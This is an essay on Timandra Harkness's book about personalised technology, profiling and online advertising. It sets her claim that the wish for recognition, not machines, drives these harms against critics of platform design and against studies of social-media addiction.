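# Timandra Harkness's "Technology Is Not the Problem": the argument that people, not machines, drive the harms of personalised technology

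## The book, its author and how online profiling works

*Technology Is Not the Problem* (2024) is a non-fiction book by the British writer and broadcaster Timandra Harkness. It is about personalised technology, meaning apps, websites and services that use data about people to tailor products, adverts, news or messages to an individual or a small group. Companies collect this data as people browse, shop and post, and use it to build a profile of each person, a set of facts and guesses that Harkness also calls a digital double. Most users now know roughly how this works, and Harkness asks why they keep using the technology anyway. She answers that they want other people to recognise them as who they feel they are. She therefore looks for the root of the problem in people and their culture, while many critics of the technology industry focus on how companies design their platforms and make money.

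HQ, an imprint of HarperCollins, published the hardback on 23 May 2024, at 384 pages and £20. The paperback followed in July 2025.

### The author

Harkness came to science through comedy. Her first degree was in film and drama, and she and the neuroscientist Helen Pilcher formed a double act, which Harkness describes in the *Biography* on her website as the UK's first in comedy science. In 2010 she and the mathematician Matt Parker wrote and performed a show about the mathematics of death. She also has a degree in mathematics and statistics and a master's in philosophy from Birkbeck College, London, where she is now working on a second master's.

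Much of her career has been in radio. She and Leo Johnson presented BBC Radio 4's *FutureProofing*, a series on the social, economic and political effects of big ideas, many of them technological. She was resident reporter for eight seasons of *The Human Zoo*, a series on social psychology, and made two series about how to argue better, *How To Disagree* and *Steelmanning* (to steelman an opponent is to put their case in its strongest form). Her documentaries include *Data, Data Everywhere* and *What Has Sat-Nav Done To Our Brains?*

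She also sits on the Council of the Royal Statistical Society. In January 2024 the society's magazine, Significance, announced her as the new chair of its editorial board, whose job includes making sure that articles describe and apply statistical methods correctly.

Bloomsbury published Harkness's first book, *Big Data: Does Size Matter?*, in 2016. It starts with what data is and what makes it "big", then covers its uses in science, business, politics, city planning and self-tracking. On the *Books* page of her website, Harkness lists questions from the book, including whether the reader is a data point or a human being.

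### From "how" to "why"

Harkness began the second book as a sequel to *Big Data*. In *The Problem Isn't Technology, It's Us*, a podcast interview for the magazine Quillette, she told Italia that she had started her research about five years earlier. She meant to explain how companies collect data, use it to profile people, and target them with adverts, services and feeds. While she was writing *Big Data*, people she told about profiling were surprised and horrified. Several years later, most people already had some idea of it, even if they could not have given the details.

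Harkness was still puzzled by people's behaviour, including her own. People say they hate profiling, but are annoyed when a profile gets them wrong. She complains that she spends far too much time on social media, but keeps going back to it. She found she was "more interested in the why than the how".

An invitation to talk to fashion companies about data helped Harkness settle on an answer. She had to work out what data was changing for these firms. She decided that they were still mainly selling people things to show others who they are, but that much of this now happened online. The book took longer than planned. NEXT Conference's speaker page, *Timandra Harkness*, had listed it for 2023 and already gave its subject as the changing relationship between human identity and technology.

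### The plan of the book

Harkness asks where society is now, how it got here, why anyone should care, and what should happen next. The book has eleven chapters. Judging by their titles, they contribute to the argument as follows.

| Chapters | Titles | Job in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | From Mass Production to Customised Consumption; From Mass Media to Your Own Channel; From Mass Movements to the Personal Is Political | The history: how goods, media and politics turned towards the individual |
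| 4–5 | From File Cards to Profiles: Technology; From Necessity to Freedom: Choice | The conditions: better tools for sorting people, and more for people to choose from |
| 6–8 | Pilgrims of Ourselves: Identity; The Narcissist in the Hall of Mirrors; Right for You and Only You | The person at the centre of it, and what personalisation offers that person |
| 9 | It's Not the Technology – it's Us | The verdict |
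| 10–11 | Rescuing the Person from the Personalised Century; Courage and Hope | The remedies |

In chapter 10, Harkness calls the present age the "Personalised Century". It follows the mass century, the age of mass production, mass media and mass political movements.

No chapter title mentions AI or surveillance, which is unusual in a recent book on data and the people who profit from it. In a passage that Italia read aloud, Harkness expects digital data and AI to be everywhere in the next 30 years or so, but she still picks identity as the idea that will most influence Western societies.

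### How software infers a profile

Harkness's best illustration of profiling is an experiment on herself. After the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data in political campaigns, she wanted to know how accurately data could reveal a person's psychology. She found an online test from a psychometrics centre at Cambridge University, which had not been involved in the consultancy's work. She answered the questionnaire, then gave the software access to her Twitter feed to compare the results. The psychological findings differed slightly, and the software got both her sex and her age wrong, putting her down as male and about 30.

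Twitter also made guesses about its users, who could look them up at the time. It listed Harkness's interests as maths, motorcycles, science, politics and engineering. She admitted that if someone had shown her that list and made her choose between a man and a woman, she could see why the answer would be "a man".

The software makes such guesses by comparing people. It holds records of what many people do online, and some of them have stated their age and sex. It turns each person's activity into numbers, such as how often they post about engineering, and treats each number as a position along one axis, so that each person becomes a point in a space with very many dimensions. When a new person arrives, the software finds the closest points belonging to people whose age and sex are known, and gives the newcomer the age and sex that best match theirs.

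Harkness says that on average she is a 30-year-old man, meaning that profiling guesses her traits from those of similar accounts. Suppose that 80 of the 100 accounts most like hers belong to men. "Male" is then the best guess for any account in that group, but it will be wrong about one time in five, as it is for Harkness. She contrasts this with how friends know each other. A friend predicts what Harkness will do by imagining being her, without needing to compare her with millions of strangers.

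Profiles also change, and users can change them themselves. Twitter eventually identified Harkness as a woman, but she disliked the adverts that followed, so she changed her settings to say she was a man. She did not mind being wrongly listed as a man, but she was outraged when Twitter showed her an advert for Aston Villa's football strip, even though she was wearing a Liverpool hat in her profile picture.

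How much an error matters depends on how the guess is used. An advertiser can tolerate a fair number of misses, but Harkness points out that the same error rate is serious when diagnosing an illness or picking out people who might be dangerous. Accurate guesses can also do harm. Italia brought up the book's example of job adverts. If software shows an advert to the people most likely to click on it, who in many fields are men, fewer women see the job and fewer apply. An employer who wanted a more diverse staff is then worse off, even though the software worked efficiently.

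### Real-time bidding

Companies make money from profiles chiefly through advertising, much of it sold through real-time bidding, an automatic auction that sells an advertising space to one advertiser while the page is loading. At first Google sold adverts attached to search terms such as "cheap flights to San Francisco". The London Review of Books' *Cookies, Pixels and Fingerprints* recounts that advertisers could later pay to reach a particular person who had clicked on a link a fraction of a second before. One way to identify that person is with a cookie, a small file that a website leaves in the browser.

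Harkness describes the auction to Italia in roughly these steps:

1. Someone opens a web page or a social media feed that has an advertising space to fill.
2. The company in charge of the space offers it for sale. This is often Google or Meta, even on sites that neither of them owns. The offer includes the time, the place and the categories into which the viewer seems to fall.
3. Advertisers who want to reach people in those categories bid what it is worth to them to show this advert to this person now.
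4. The company may apply some controls, so that the viewer does not see the same advert over and over or one that is completely irrelevant.
5. In most cases the highest bid wins, and the advert appears as the page finishes loading.

Harkness shows what a profile is worth in such an auction with an example from an advertising platform's own instructions. Reaching a football fan might cost a dollar, while reaching a male football fan in Argentina might cost $1.32 because the target is more precise.

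The same figures appear in Google's *About bidding features in Display campaigns*, a help page for advertisers. In its example, an advertiser bids $1 for people whom Google classes as soccer fans, then adds 20 per cent for men and 10 per cent for people in Argentina. The first increase raises the bid to $1.20 and the second applies to that new total, so the bid for a male soccer fan in Argentina is $1.32.

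Harkness has the arithmetic right, but she writes as if the platform were quoting a price. In Google's version, the advertiser chooses all three numbers before any auction starts. The $1.32 is the most this advertiser offers for a click from the fan. It doesn't show that Argentine men are expensive to reach, or that precise targeting always costs more. A firm that sells women's football boots could lower its bid for men, since Google accepts adjustments at this level from a cut of 90 per cent to a rise of 900 per cent.

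The example also describes bidding by hand. Google offers automated strategies, called Smart Bidding. The advertiser states a goal, such as the most sales, and Google's software sets the bids. According to Google's *About bid adjustments*, these strategies generally ignore percentages that the advertiser enters by hand. Nobody at the advertiser then needs to decide how much to bid to reach a man in Argentina.

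Advertisers pay by the click, which helps to explain why they tolerate bad guesses. If Google classified Harkness as a man, the advertiser in the example would raise its bid by a fifth to reach her, but it would pay nothing unless she clicked.

Political campaigns use similar tools for micro-targeting, which means sending different messages to very small groups chosen by their data. A party that once printed one leaflet for all of Woolwich, in south-east London, can now buy data about residents from a broker and pick an advert to suit each person's preoccupations. It can also test several versions and drop the ones that get no response. Harkness accepts that campaigners have always tailored what they say, but it bothers her that voters can't see what their neighbours have been promised and so have no common set of promises to argue about.

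### Determinism and fatalism

Harkness does not dispute that these profiling systems exist and work tolerably well. Her title concerns what causes the harm, an old debate in the study of technology. Technological determinism is the view that technology is the main cause of social change. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, define it more strictly, as the idea that technology alone shapes society and, through society, history. They report that scholars of science and technology have conclusively rejected it. The opposing view, the social construction of technology, holds that society shapes technology and determines its effects.

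Technological fatalism is the belief that nothing people do can alter the course technology takes. In *Moral outsourcing from humans to machines*, the writer Kenan Malik (2023) finds it in public discussion of AI. He argues that people worry about AI eliminating jobs, when governments and corporations make the decisions that matter. Headlines about racist algorithms barely mention the people who wrote and deployed them. Malik thinks this fatalism is itself harmful, because people who see themselves as victims of machines come to treat regulation as protection handed down from above rather than as a way to shape the technology together.

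Someone can lean towards determinism without being a fatalist. For example, a campaigner might blame social media platforms for most of the harm but still want the law to make companies rebuild them.

Harkness uses neither "determinism" nor "fatalism" in the interview with Italia or in her own summary of the book. She prefers to speak of agency, people's capacity to choose and act, and so to be responsible for what follows. In the summary she complains that people now understand themselves through "identity, not agency". She also denies that their surrender to technology is a sign of its "supernatural powers", which comes close to rejecting fatalism. She rejects determinism less absolutely than her title does. In the passage that Italia read aloud, Harkness concedes that technology makes it ever easier to choose from a menu of ready-made options, and harder for people to find directions of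 their own.

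## Harkness's argument: people accept profiling because they want to be recognised

Harkness accepts that technology makes matters worse, but she puts it second because, in her account, the wish for a personalised world came first. In *Technology – STILL not the problem*, a post about the paperback, she says that much of the book is history and gives its central argument as "we shape technology, not vice versa". At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

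1. In the mass century, most people in Western countries bought standard goods, followed the same few newspapers and channels, and took part in politics through large movements. From about the 1960s, companies, media and politicians began to cater to the individual.
2. Three things made the change possible. Technology could sort people and respond to each of them, people had far more to choose from, and they came to understand themselves through identity, which means both an inner sense of self and the version of it they show to others.
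3. Someone who inherits a trade, a faith and a way of life has little cause to ask whether they fit. Someone who has chosen them can always wonder whether the choice was right.
4. That doubt makes people look to others for reassurance. They want recognition: they want others to see them as the person they take themselves to be.
5. Personalised technology supplies recognition in small doses, such as a like, a reply or a feed that suits them. No dose settles the doubt for long, so people come back for more and hand over more data as they do.

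If Harkness is right, a law that ended profiling would not remove people's need to be recognised, and they would look for something else to meet it.

### From the mass century to the Personalised Century

Harkness already used both names in a 2019 lecture at The Academy, a summer school, where she associated the twentieth century with the masses and the twenty-first with the individual. She gave Italia looser dates, saying that the mass century began with the Industrial Revolution and that the Personalised Century was getting under way by the 1960s or 1970s, at least in Western Europe, America and Australia.

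Cars are her simplest example. Ford once sold everybody the same affordable model. A buyer now picks the engine, the colour, the trim and perhaps a heated steering wheel, and pays a deposit before the factory starts work. Newspaper readers used to get the same stories in the same order. Harkness also remembers when the launch of Channel 4 gave Britain a fourth television channel. Today everyone has a feed that nobody else sees. In politics, she treats the miners' strike of the 1980s as a turning point away from arguments about class and economics. She also cites surveys, from memory, in which people identify less strongly with a party than they once did but mind more if their child marries someone from the other side.

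She does not regard all this as decline. In a 2021 talk, which NEXT Conference wrote up, she pointed out that Scottish law banned sexual relationships between men until 1980, and that two men there can now marry and adopt, after a mass movement won them the right to be different.

The scheme is historical interpretation, which Harkness herself calls "very sweeping" and expects to make historians "have a fit". Her examples illustrate the change, but she offers no measure for comparing 1950 with today. Some of the examples are also shaky. According to the notes of the 2021 talk, half a billion people watched the moon landing in 1969, about a quarter of everyone then alive. The world had roughly 3.6 billion people, so the share was nearer one in seven. The talk contrasted that shared event with the children's song "Baby Shark", which has had more views than there are people on earth and which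 spread from person to person without any gatekeeper choosing it. But a song that popular still seems to be mass culture, even if it spread differently.

Harkness partly allows for this. She told Italia that "at heart, we still live in a mass society", in which companies and campaigns adjust what they offer to suit small groups, but a product such as the customised Ford still comes off a production line.

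### From choice to doubt, and from doubt to recognition

The argument depends mostly on its middle steps, which are psychological. In the 2021 talk, Harkness said that people are now unlikely to copy their parents' relationships, work or way of life, and that so much choice can make them insecure, so they want others to reflect their choices back to them and approve.

In *The narcissism of the digital world*, an edited extract from the book, Harkness (2024) gives the example of the singer Sam Smith. In 2019 Smith announced on Instagram that they were changing their pronouns to they/them, and added, "I hope you can see me like I see myself now." Harkness asks why a wealthy singer with millions of fans should care so much what strangers say, and finds the answer in that sentence. The sentence is clearly a request for recognition, but it is poor evidence for the previous step in Harkness's argument,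 because Smith writes of a lifelong struggle over gender and does not mention having too many options.

People also care who recognises them. In 2019 a New Zealand mobile company ran a television advert that greeted streaming viewers by name if they had one of the 200 most popular names. Channel 4 had tried something similar in Britain in 2017, and viewers did not like it. Harkness compares a friend calling out from across the street with an over-familiar stranger in the living room. This helps her case that people want recognition from each other, but it also raises the question of why they would accept a substitute from software. She answers in the paperback post that technology only promises to meet the need. She argues that other people could meet it properly, and that in their company each person would also have to accept that everyone else is just as much an individual.

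Convenience explains some personalisation better than recognition does. Harkness used to carry a London A–Z street atlas and work out her own route. Her phone now shows her a choice of routes, when the bus is due and her position as a blue dot. She uses this to show how information has come to fit the individual, but nobody else sees the dot, and it gives her no recognition. According to the publisher's summary of the book, people give up intimate facts in return for a world that is "exponentially easier to navigate", which is a gain in convenience. The wish for recognition is a good explanation of why people post photographs and count the likes, but a weak one of why they let an app track their location.

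Harkness traces the modern idea of identity through centuries of mainly European thought, back past the time of Michelangelo, Machiavelli and Luther, but personalised feeds are also popular far outside Europe and its former colonies, and the company that created TikTok is Chinese. If people with other traditions of thinking about the self take to these feeds just as readily, then either the need for recognition is much older and more widespread than her history suggests, or something else keeps them scrolling. Harkness calls the urge for self-expression "deep and ancient", but she also ties today's insecurities to "our unique time and place in history".

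### Narcissus, and the difference between "what" and "who"

In the Greek myth, Narcissus falls in love with his own reflection in a pool. Harkness thinks screens are more seductive than the pool because they come with an audience. People see a flattering, edited version of themselves online, and take likes and replies as assurance that others admire it too. She told Italia that control is part of the attraction, since users decide what they post and, up to a point, who can answer. She suggests that if they had complete control, they would be satisfied and stop coming back.

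Harkness's Narcissus has too little sense of self to manage without applause. The comparison can mislead because "narcissist" usually means someone with too much self-regard. She writes, "We have personalising technology because of our shrinking sense of who we are."

Harkness explains the damage by distinguishing what a person is from who a person is. What someone is consists of things others can observe, measure and categorise, such as age, sex, job and interests. Who someone is can't be listed in this way, because a person can think again, change and do something new. A profile records only what someone is, so Harkness's digital double can't decide to do anything she hasn't done before. Yet the job adverts and possible partners she sees online are those that suit the double, and she never learns what else there was.

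Harkness makes the same complaint about identity in a passage that Italia read out at the end of their interview. Forming an identity for others to recognise, she writes, resembles having a digital doppelganger, since both involve "a pinning down of a person who should be ever changing". Better software would not solve this, because even a perfectly accurate profile would describe only who a person had been so far. Someone who asks the world to affirm a settled identity pins herself down in the same way that a profiler does.

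The most original part of the argument is that the need for recognition looks self-defeating. People want others to see who they are, but they can mostly only display what they are, and that is mostly what others can affirm with a tap. According to the publisher's summary, they see themselves as "the objects of others' recognition" when they could author their own lives. In one place the summary calls the book *Recognised*, apparently an earlier title.

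### The case of Kevin Price

Harkness's main political example has little to do with technology. It concerns Kevin Price, who was a porter at Clare College, Cambridge, and a Labour councillor. Cambridge City Council's *Councillor Kevin Price* lists him as a member from 1992 to 1996 and again from 2011. When he left, the council's leader praised his record on council housing and homelessness (Cambridge Labour Party, 2020). Harkness chose him partly for this background. He had joined his first trade union in 1975, and she saw him as someone who had lived through the change from the old politics to the new.

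On 22 October 2020 Price resigned during a debate on a motion that began "Trans women are women. Trans men are men." The council passed the motion by 30 votes to none, with four abstentions. Harkness told Italia that Price supported equal rights for trans people but thought the council should not assert something people disagreed about. His speech was stronger than her account suggests. *Labour councillor who quit rather than supporting trans rights faces calls to step down* (PinkNews, 2020) quotes him as saying that the motion would "send a chill down the spines of many women".

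Some Clare students then wanted him to resign or be suspended. The college did not dismiss him, and Harkness corrected Italia, who thought it had. He was still a porter there in 2024, when Varsity's *Clare porter's 'upsetting' tweets spark student outrage* reported new complaints, this time about his online posts.

Harkness rejects the comparison some people made between the students' campaign and McCarthyism, the hunt for communists in 1950s America. Senator McCarthy feared what communists might do to the United States in its contest with a rival power, whereas the students, on her reading, feared that Price "might not see them the same way they see themselves". Nobody suggested a physical threat, she writes, but the students felt the mismatch as a kind of violence. For her, people's demand that others see them as they see themselves sums up the new form of politics.

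The students gave more practical reasons. Porters at Clare look after security and are a first point of contact for students in an emergency. The students' union's LGBT+ officer told PinkNews that porters have a duty of "care and pastoral" support, and that Price's comments undermined his ability to provide it to trans and non-binary students. The officer added that students no longer felt safe at Clare, which was their home. A former trans representative called Price a "potential risk". In 2024 a trans student told Varsity that many students had "felt unable to rely on him".

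Harkness's reading fits some of this language, such as the union's wish that trans students should feel "empowered" by their college. But it leaves out Price's job as a porter. A student who avoids the porter in an emergency may go without help, and that would matter even to someone who didn't care about recognition. On the other hand, none of the students PinkNews quoted gave an example of Price failing or mistreating anyone, so their worry was about what he might do.

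The students did not all agree either. The news report *Students call for ex-councillor to step down from Cambridge University role* quotes one who found his speech "measured and principled" and another who saw the matter as one of labour rights. Price's defenders also wanted an institution to rule on how others should see him. In its *Letter to Lord Grabiner* (2020), the Free Speech Union, which campaigns for people in his position, asked the Master of Clare to declare that Price was neither a "transphobe" nor a "bigot", and to consider formally warning two of the students.

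The case shows that arguments about recognition can become fierce on more than one side, but it isn't evidence that the need for recognition drives people to use personalised technology, because the quarrel began with a speech and a vote in a council meeting.

### What Harkness would have people do

Harkness's remedies all involve giving up some control. She asks readers to imagine looking back from their deathbed, and suggests that they would rather be remembered for raising kind children, finishing a PhD after years of work or turning an overgrown yard into a garden than for how they appeared online. These things demand "effort, imagination and risk-taking", and no menu of ready-made options includes them. In the extract she says people would want recognition for their achievements, so the need for recognition remains but is directed at something harder to fake.

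Most of Harkness's advice involves other people. During the pandemic she was disheartened by how easily some people accepted watching football and concerts on a screen, because being in the crowd is part of the event. The return of large public events encourages her. She also values friends who don't just mirror a person's self-image, because they can tell that person when they are about to behave badly or have a talent they haven't noticed. In the 2021 talk she compared identity to a colour of paint, which means little until someone mixes it with other colours.

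Harkness means some of this to be uncomfortable. She was appalled by a survey in which American teenagers preferred texting their friends to meeting them, though she remembered her own teens and understood why. A text gives you a moment to think, and nobody can see your face. But she believes that people learn to get on with each other through the awkwardness that texting spares them. Her smallest remedy, which works in the same way, is to find your way around a new city with a map instead of following the dot on your phone. She says you will remember the place better, and you may well get lost and have to ask a stranger for directions.

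These are modest measures for a condition that Harkness traces through several centuries of European thought. One person buying an atlas does not change a culture that rewards self-display, and someone who leaves social media may lose touch with friends who stay. Following the advice also risks becoming another lifestyle choice to post about. In her defence, a culture is made up of habits, and several of her remedies, such as crowds and friendship, involve more than one person. But crowds also need grounds, halls and tickets that people can afford, and these depend on councils and companies as well as on individual courage.

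Harkness widens the remedy a little in the paperback post. She complains that governments seem unable to propose a policy without including AI or an app, and attributes this to the same lack of confidence that makes people blame technology for their troubles. She wants people to act, make mistakes and take responsibility for what they start, and says there is no app for that.

### Acting before there is proof

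In *Scepticism won't save you*, a review of *Proof* by Adam Kucharski, a mathematician who advised the British government during Covid, Harkness comes closest to explaining how a whole society might change. Harkness (2025) begins with "In Praise of Doubt", a poem that Bertolt Brecht wrote in exile from Nazi Germany in 1939. Brecht admires the doubt that makes downtrodden people question whether their place in the world is inevitable, but he has no patience with people who doubt in order to avoid a decision. Harkness sees this second kind of doubt in a public that has grown cynical about experts and promises of social change, and she calls it fatalistic.

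Harkness thinks more evidence won't solve this. Correlations let people predict what will happen if they do more of the same, but to make something new they need to understand causes. Her book treats profiles as having the same limitation as correlations. Even knowing the causes doesn't settle a political argument, because people also have to believe that change is possible. Kucharski found that he could persuade friends and relatives who were wary of vaccines only by taking the time to learn and answer each person's doubts.

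Harkness gives the example of Abraham Lincoln, who borrowed a method of proof from Euclid to argue that no one could rightfully enslave another person. The logic may have helped him win the presidency, but it did not free anyone. Emancipation took people who could imagine a different society and convince others that it was possible. Harkness concludes that no one can prove beforehand that enough minds will change, so at some point "you just have to act on the strength of your conviction".

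This is a sound reply to fatalism, since nobody would ever start a campaign if they first needed proof that it would succeed. It fits her remedies for personalised life less well. She does not say how getting lost in a strange city would lead to persuading a society. Slavery in the United States ended with a civil war and a constitutional amendment, so her example supports campaigning to change the law at least as well as it supports putting the phone away.

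## The book's reception and the case that platform design causes the harm

Harkness's publisher gathered plenty of praise for *Technology Is Not the Problem*, but independent critics have written little about it. There seems to be no full-length critical review in any British newspaper, or in *Significance* or *Engineering and Technology*, two magazines whose readers the book would suit. Harkness chairs the editorial board of *Significance*, so a review there would have been awkward.

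Most of the praise consists of endorsements, which publishers collect from other writers to help sell a book. The praise may well be deserved, but publishers don't print the opinions of people who disliked the book. One bookseller's page for Harkness's paperback lists nine endorsements under the heading "Critics Review", though none is a review. Matt Ridley, who wrote *How Innovation Works*, calls the book bold and insightful. Stian Westlake, who heads the Economic and Social Research Council, finds it balanced, and the broadcaster Tiffany Jenkins calls it a must-read. The journalist Jenny Kleeman likes being reminded of "our own agency". Pete Etchells, whose book *Unlocked* is about screen time, calls it essential reading, and Harkness recommends *Unlocked* in return in *Technology*, her post about the paperback.

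Apart from the publisher's material, there is Italia's friendly interview for Quillette and a short notice in the magazine Storizen, *Technology is Not the Problem by Timandra Harkness* (2025). The notice mostly summarises the book and presents Harkness as an opponent of the view that technology is "solely responsible" for changes in society and behaviour, which is easy to oppose because few serious critics hold it.

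A reviewer of a different book, *The Web We Weave*, which also attacks panic about the internet, raises a more useful objection. In Christianity Today's *The Internet’s Sins Are Our Sins. But It Shouldn’t Escape All Blame* (2024), the reviewer complains that the book's author forgets that tools shape people just as people shape tools. The same complaint could be made against Harkness's claim that people shape technology, and not the reverse.

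### The case against the companies

Shoshana Zuboff, who taught at Harvard Business School, made the best-known case against tech companies in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). New Left Review's *Mind Forged Manacles* groups her book with other recent books that attack the tech giants' power and its effect on democracy.

Zuboff begins with Google, which found in its early years that it had more data about people's searches than it needed to improve its search engine. It used the surplus to predict which adverts people would click on, and advertisers paid to benefit from those predictions. Other companies copied the method. Competition then pushed them all to make more reliable predictions, and the most reliable way to predict what someone will do is to steer them into doing it. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game that sends players to real places to catch imaginary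 creatures. Players enjoyed the game, while businesses paid its makers to be among those places so that players would turn up at their doors.

Zuboff argues that the same devices could exist without this way of making money. She doesn't blame technology itself, so she could accept the title of Harkness's book, but she would object to the title of its ninth chapter, "It's Not the Technology – it's Us", because it leaves out the companies.

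The political theorist Langdon Winner puts more weight on the technology itself. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he argues that a design can settle who gains and who loses, even if nobody intended it to. He gives the example of a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers developed in California. Only large farms could afford it, and as it spread, many small growers went out of business and many pickers lost their jobs. Winner also thinks that some technologies need a particular kind of authority to work. Even a democratic country needs a strict chain of command to control an atomic bomb.

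On Winner's view, it matters that a social network has a "like" button and shows everyone the total. Its designers may only have wanted to save people the trouble of writing a reply, but they also gave every user a public score. Profiling likewise puts a great deal of knowledge in few hands, because the software has to compare each person with millions of others. Harkness sees this as clearly as Zuboff does, and describes "an asymmetric world" in which a few organisations collect data about everyone. She compares a home full of smart speakers to *Wolf Hall*, Hilary Mantel's novel about the Tudor court, because the house is full of attentive servants whose real masters live elsewhere.

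People who call technology a neutral tool tend to miss all this. According to King, in *Richard King reviews Techno by Marcus Smith*, they talk about misuse, safety and the "guardrails" a government might put up, but seldom ask where the technology is leading or who built it. Harkness does ask who built it and answers that we did, but Winner would want to know which people she means.

### What Harkness concedes

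Harkness concedes much of the critics' case. Besides admitting that technology makes it easier to pick from a ready-made menu, she says that companies design social media "to keep us coming back for more". In *Technology* she raises the main objection herself, that even if technology didn't create a society of isolated individuals, it surely shapes one. She agrees, and says that new technologies have always changed how people live. The bicycle, for instance, let working-class people find spouses further from home. But she adds that technology develops in response to what people want from it.

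Harkness and her opponents agree that people bring needs to their screens and that companies design products to exploit those needs. They disagree about whether the needs or the product design causes more of the harm, and about which of them people can change.

New Left Review reports that Nicholas Carr, Sherry Turkle and Jaron Lanier, who have written about the psychological effects of the internet, believe that it encourages narcissism, but Harkness thinks that the weak sense of self came first. She may be right about the order, but that wouldn't settle which cause matters more now. She points out that social media is not the first habit people have found hard to break, citing the brewers of ancient Sumer. But even though people have wanted beer for thousands of years, governments still tax it and license the places that sell it, because price and opening hours affect how much people drink.

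Harkness also doesn't make clear who "we" are when she says that technology responds to what "we" want. On most social media the advertisers pay, and what they want may differ from what users want. Even when users pay, a company can profit by holding back what they came for. Italia tells Harkness that dating apps repeatedly ask her for more money to see a larger or better selection of men, or to improve the chance that a man will see she likes him, and that she cannot tell whether paying works. Harkness agrees that it sounds horrible. Italia's wish to meet someone explains why she opened the apps, but the companies' business model better explains why she finds them so frustrating.

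### Habit or desire

If people use social media because it gives them something they want, they should be fairly content with how much they use it. The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested this with an experiment in *Digital Addiction*. They define addiction as habit formation combined with poor self-control. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and poor self-control means that people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

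In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Each participant installed an app that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. The researchers then tried two treatments, assigning people to each at random.

To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others, a fall of 39 per cent. Using the apps less also made them want the apps less, and they still used them for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

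To test self-control, the researchers let some participants set daily limits for each app, which most of them could not override immediately. Setting limits was optional, but 89 per cent did so at some point, and in the last weeks of the study 78 per cent still had limits strict enough to have cut their earlier use. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks, presumably because they didn't trust themselves to close the apps.

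The researchers put these results into a mathematical model to estimate how much people would use the apps if they had no trouble with self-control. The 22 minutes measure only the direct effect, but using the apps less today also weakens the habit, which reduces use on later days. With this included, the estimated reduction is 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of the original total.

This is a smaller problem for Harkness than it may seem. She never claims that people are content with their screen time, and she describes a need that no number of likes can satisfy, so we would expect people to return more often than they intend. The estimate also implies that people would presumably choose about two-thirds of their use in advance. When the researchers asked about smartphones generally, 42 per cent of participants said they used theirs the right amount.

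In a passage that Italia read aloud, Harkness calls the needs behind personalised technology "emotional, psychological, even existential". On that view, it is harder to explain why people gave up more than a third of their time on these apps for only $2.50 an hour. Perhaps they cut out aimless scrolling that didn't matter much to them and kept checking for replies because they still wanted recognition.

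The limits people chose for each app also suggest that the need to be seen is not the main thing keeping them on their phones against their better judgement. Applied to their earlier use, the limits would have cut Facebook by 20 minutes a day, browsers by 10, YouTube by 8 and Instagram by 6. That is about a third of the average starting time on YouTube and a quarter on Instagram. If the need to be seen were the main cause, one would expect a larger proportional cut on Instagram, which is full of people presenting themselves to an audience, than on YouTube, where most people go to watch. Harkness could reply that a feed that suits the viewer is also a form of recognition, but then the word covers almost anything a person might enjoy.

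Allcott and colleagues changed what people earned and what limits they could set, but not the apps, so none of this shows that design is to blame. They can't say how much of the 48 minutes is due to endless feeds and how much to boredom during a pandemic. Their sample was younger, more educated and more heavily female than the American public, although the estimate rises when they adjust for such differences. The benefits were also modest, as people who took the payments reported better concentration but no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

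*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper based on the same experiment, comes closer to addressing design. It distinguishes features that people enjoy and would choose again from features that they use in the moment but would rather not have. Both kinds increase the time spent on an app, and the paper calls for more research on how to tell them apart. In March 2026, in the first social media addiction case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in how they designed their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Thousands more cases are pending.

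The same paper gives reason to think that small design changes could help. Most phones and platforms already let people set time limits, but the setting is deep in a menu and few people use it. The participants who set limits so readily had a survey to guide them through the steps. They didn't first need the stronger sense of self that Harkness's argument might suggest is necessary.

### Staying because everyone else stays

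Wasted time doesn't prove that people would be better off without social media. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of poor self-control at roughly $20 billion a year for American users, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. Economists usually make these estimates of worth by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up a platform.

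Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023) that this method can mislead because it assumes everyone else will keep using the platform. Someone who leaves a popular platform may be excluded, just as someone without luxury brands may seem to have low status. The payment she would want for leaving would partly compensate her for the harm of being the only one to leave.

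Suppose a student would want $50 to leave TikTok for a month while her friends stay on it. The usual method values TikTok at $50 to her. Now suppose all her friends would leave at the same time, and she would pay $10 to make that happen. She would be better off if TikTok didn't exist, and the $50 mostly measures her fear of missing out. (The sums are invented.)

In the final version, Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) report that college students, who had real incentives to answer honestly, showed this pattern for both TikTok and Instagram. The platforms made the students better off by the usual measure, but the overall effect was negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who stay away. They call this a product market trap, in which active users of a platform would prefer it not to exist.

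This is the strongest evidence against inferring what people want from what they do. A student in the trap goes back because her friends are there, and she may be secure in who she is.

The results don't clearly support Zuboff either. A platform with no adverts, profiling or algorithmic feed could trap people in the same way if their friends used it. The fear of being left out reflects a social need of the sort Harkness writes about, and she came to her argument partly through fashion, where people have long bought things because of what others would think. The results also come from college students, who may mind being left out more than older adults do.

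Where the trap does exist, joint action is an easier way out than individual courage. Allcott and colleagues describe Wait Until 8th, an American campaign that asks parents not to give their children smartphones until the end of eighth grade, when they are about 14. A family's pledge takes effect only once ten families from the same school year have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. More than 145,000 families have joined since 2017. Harkness should like this, since it relies on people acting together and needs no app. But schools and governments can do the same thing faster. By May 2026 at least 37 US states had laws or policies restricting phones in schools.

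### Identity, feeds and political hostility

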